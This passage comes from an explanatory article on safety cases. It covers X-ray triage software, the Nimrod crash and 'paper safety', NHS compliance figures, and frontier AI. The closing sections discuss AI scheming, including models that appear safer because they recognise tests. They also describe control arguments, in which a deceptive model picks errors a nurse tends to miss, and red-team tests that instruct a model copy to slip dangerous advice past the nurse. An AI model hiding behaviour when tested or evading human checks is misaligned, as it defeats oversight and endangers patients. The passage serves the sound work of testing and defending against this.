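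| At most 1 in 200 missed patients dies because of the delay | A radiologist reads every film, and a cap on waiting time limits the delay | Records of waiting times, published cases and three doctors' estimates | Staff may take a missing flag as reassurance and read the film less carefully | Open |
| Neither figure gets worse over time | The hospital tests each version before installing it and monitors the results | The maker's version records, a contract that guarantees notice, and monthly counts of misses | Patients or machines may change without an update | Partly answered: monitoring would take about ten months to detect a fall in sensitivity to 80% |

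If 2% of patients have a collapsed lung, the expected death rate is at most 2% × 14% × 1/200, or 1.4 per 100,000 patients. That is within the limit if all the claims hold.

The weakest step is the claim that at most 1 in 200 missed patients dies, and better accuracy tests would do little to support it. By the rule of three, the hospital would need to follow 600 missed patients without a death, which would take 50 years at one miss a month. If the true rate were 1 in 50, the risk would be 5.6 deaths per 100,000, nearly three times the limit.

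The hospital could at least test the rebuttal outside the emergency department by asking radiologists to read 100 old films of collapsed lungs mixed with normal ones, some with the software and some without. If they missed more unflagged collapses when they had the software, the hospital would know that the reassurance problem was real and roughly how large it was.

A safety case can still be useful when a rebuttal to it remains open. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a case for an AI agent at a company called RobotCorp, with a table of rebuttals to that case. One is that using the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. The table lists it as open and high, with a note that more evidence cannot resolve it. A manager who reads the table can still decide to use the agent, knowing that this concern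 is unresolved.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry and spread to other dangerous work. The 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, gave them a large boost, according to *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021).

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. The manufacturers had taken four years to write the plane's safety case, but about 40% of the risks in it were still open or lacked proper precautions, including the one that destroyed the plane.

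*The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, later said that nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped to write the case, that few people there knew it existed, and that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he blamed a culture of "paper safety", in which consultants wrote long documents to show that equipment was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be, and auditors then checked the process but not the substance.

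Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted them to be short, written in-house and kept up to date, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The equivalent people for the X-ray software are radiologists and emergency staff, who know what happens to an unflagged film at night. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would not start by assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases.

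It is hard to establish whether safety cases prevent accidents. Zotov credits them with ending a run of major accidents in the North Sea, but Britain also changed its offshore regulator and many working practices after Piper Alpha. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little evidence beyond interviews, anecdotes and literature reviews. All three work on safety cases at the University of York, which makes this admission more credible. They add that poor evidence does not show that the method fails, and that most other safety methods also lack good evidence.

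### Safety cases for medical software

In 2010 the FDA began asking makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body, to include safety cases in their 510(k) applications. When it issued the final guidance, the FDA (2014) explained that many pumps had design faults that makers could have corrected through verification and validation. Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reported that the agency did not consider the first safety cases particularly successful.

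England has gone further, and since 2012 its law has required a safety case from the manufacturer of a digital tool used in National Health Service (NHS) care and another from each organisation that uses the tool. The hospital's case for the X-ray software would be of the second kind. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, used freedom of information requests in 2025 to find out how many tools had these safety cases. Where organisations gave enough information, 17.3% of tools in use had both, and 70.1% had neither.

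These figures cover all digital tools, not just AI, and depend on the organisations' own records. Two of the researchers also run businesses that sell clinical safety services. But the true position could be worse, because the researchers did not check the quality of the safety cases. Oskrochi and colleagues know of some that were lightly edited templates and others that organisations had copied from elsewhere without adapting them.

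Staffing explains part of the problem. The average NHS trust in the study used 107 digital tools. In August 2026, BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reported that trusts each had the equivalent of about 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers, or one for every 80 or so tools. Nobody routinely enforces the requirement. A trust is unlikely to be able to keep a detailed safety case up to date for every AI product under those conditions, so it would make sense to start with the products that could kill someone.

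### Safety cases for frontier AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks. In October 2025, Anthropic argued in a pilot report that the risk of sabotage by its deployed models was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning.

Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases begin too late. In these cases, the developer argues that a finished model is safe to release because it has found nothing wrong with the model. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not simply because it did not crash in tests. A developer should therefore start the case before training, record choices such as which data to leave out, and keep revising the case until the model is retired. This would be an improvement, but it cannot settle the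 claim about hidden behaviour, since careful training can still produce a tendency that nobody intended.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, for example, used a training method that reduced scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. At least part of that fall could have come from the model getting better at recognising the tests.

Developers have tried two approaches to this problem. The first is to argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm even if it tries, for example because it is too poor at acting secretly. Google DeepMind's researchers made such an inability argument, and the RobotCorp case builds on it. This argument weakens as models become more capable and better at recognising tests, so the RobotCorp case relies heavily on the second approach, control, which means safeguards that should work even if the model tries to get around them.

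A control argument for the symptom assistant would claim that dangerous advice is unlikely to reach a patient even if the model has a hidden tendency to give it, so the safety case would not have to show that the tendency is absent. If a nurse checks every reply and catches 95% of ordinary mistakes, the nurse would catch a smaller share from a model trying to deceive them, because it would choose errors that nurses tend to miss. Testers would have to instruct a copy of the model to slip dangerous advice past the nurse and count how often it succeeded. If the nurse caught only 60% of these replies, the case would need another safeguard, such as a fixed rule that blocks any advice to stop taking a prescribed drug.

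The copy might not try as hard as a model with its own reasons to deceive, so this result could be too optimistic. The argument also holds only while the safeguards are in place. If the hospital later removed the nurse, it would again need evidence about what the model does when nobody is checking.
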